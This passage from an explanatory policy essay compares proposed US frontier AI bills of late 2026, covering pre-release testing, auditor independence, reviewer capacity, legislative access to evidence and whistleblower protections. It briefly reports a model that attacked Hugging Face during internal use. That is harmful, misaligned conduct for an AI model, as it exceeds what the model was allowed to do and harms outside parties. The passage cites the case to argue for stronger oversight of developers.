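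Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would do better here. As introduced in July, it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, and three of its four kinds of incident didn't require any harm to have occurred, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. A broad definition also has a drawback, because officials who receive hundreds of minor reports may overlook the one that matters.

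### The December bills

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so state officials would keep whatever access they have.

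Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and released a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said in Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act after writing in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, which she had first introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte. A narrower House bill from November would involve the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes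 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

| Bill | Who tests or assesses | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Set safety standards and block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
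| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Make recommendations that a developer would generally have to follow before release |

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally and again before its release. Testing before internal use is useful for gathering evidence about misalignment because a model can do harm while only its developer is using it, as the one that attacked Hugging Face did. Evaluators inside the company could also ask to see a log on the day they heard about it.

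Testing a system can reveal failures that its developer's results don't show. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The tool was highly accurate in internal tests, but outside researchers who studied it in 2021 found that it missed two thirds of cases. An official with a right to read only the internal tests would have had reason to approve it.

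Private verification organisations can hire specialists faster than a government can, but their incentives need oversight. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act required each large developer to hire a licensed organisation to audit it. Suppose there were five such firms, each with an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A developer that could sound out all five and hire the most favourable would have a 41% chance of finding one willing to clear the model. The draft also protected the firms from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which would have removed one reason to be careful. Under the draft, CAISI could have revoked a firm's licence for a serious failure of independence, and under the July bill the GAO would report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the companies. The public would not learn from either safeguard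 which firms had turned a developer down.

Some developers will have outside auditors before Congress acts. The administration has set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. But the White House accord that six technology executives signed in September is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains. An auditor hired under it has no legal right to documents the company refuses to hand over.

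Anthropic sent members of Congress a draft bill that would require registered evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike in a closed briefing, the developer could answer the government's secret evidence before someone with no stake in the outcome. But the government would have to meet a high standard of proof, and in an emergency it would have little time to gather evidence.

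The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. That is a long time in this field, where AI models' results on UK AISI's hacking tests have risen rapidly.

### Too few people to look

Officials with a legal right to test a model may not have the staff to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposal to require CAISI to test models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Under a similar clause in the NSA bill, reviewers would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could go ahead if they did not finish.

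If five developers each released or substantially modified a model six times a year, the agency would have 30 reviews to do. A team that spends 30 days on each review can do 12 a year, so two teams would finish 24, and six models would reach the public untested. If each review took 60 days, 18 models would. Developers could also make the backlog worse, deliberately or not, by releasing their models at the same time.

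Hiring outside firms would only partly help. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the NSA bill's sponsor, argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Assessment is also getting harder, whoever does it. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that it was becoming more difficult to understand why models do what they do. Her group would gain influence if Congress agreed with it, but METR's researchers had similar trouble with OpenAI's agents.

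### From the agency to the legislature

Under most of these laws, an agency receives the evidence, and the legislators who would have to pass stronger rules see much less of it. An agency may be slow to share findings that reflect badly on its own work or its political superiors. CAISI's informal reports to the White House have already raised this worry.

Committees of Congress can demand a developer's incident logs without going through the agencies or passing a new law. They can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need "to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", Lau and colleagues reported. But a committee has to know that a document exists before it can ask for it by name, and overcoming a company's resistance can take months. House members have also formed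 an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress. A caucus has no power to compel anyone, so it will draw on members' contacts in industry and intelligence.

A legislator who reads a classified finding still has almost no way to cite it in public. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects her from prosecution for what she says in official proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on it in 1971 when he read parts of the secret Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. But few members would want to do the same with a report on a dangerous model, because their colleagues could discipline them, agencies might share less afterwards, and the details could help an attacker.

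California's annual summary is a more practical answer, because any legislator can quote it. But there are so few frontier developers that if the summary describes an unusual incident in detail, readers can probably guess whose it was. Officials who have to protect the company's identity will therefore be tempted to describe the incident vaguely. A legislature could reduce this problem by asking for figures that reveal little about any one company, such as how many incidents developers reported and how long they took to report them.

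### Employees who know what is missing

None of these rights helps much if a company conceals that it has something to report. Often only its employees then know that the evidence exists, but they can tell an official what to ask for without taking any documents.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who happened to see an alarming log would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, and much alarming conduct by an AI system may not be illegal for the company. Connecticut has also passed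 a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers, according to Tam.

Several federal proposals would protect whistleblowers. The June draft that Obernolte and Trahan released would do so, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, and so would Anthropic's draft bill. A separate bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who take their concerns to Congress as well as to federal agencies, giving lawmakers a source of evidence that does not depend on an agency's willingness to share.

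Employees have reason to want such a law. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them said "I believe we were fired for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. Outsiders cannot judge that account without seeing the company's reasons. Even if the account is wrong, the firings may make other employees less willing to speak.

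A small increase in employees' willingness to report could make officials much more likely to learn of a hidden incident. Suppose 20 employees know about an incident that their company has hidden. If each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 18% chance that officials will hear about it. If legal protection raises each employee's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance that officials will hear rises to 64%. A company that thinks it will probably be found out has a strong reason to report the incident first.

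Whistleblowers can be wrong. An employee may have seen one log out of thousands or may resent a manager, and employees who are worried are more likely to come forward. Officials should therefore treat a report mainly as a reason to look further. In California, they would have to start an investigation or a lawsuit to see the records behind it, while the AI Office in Brussels could send the company a list of questions the same week.
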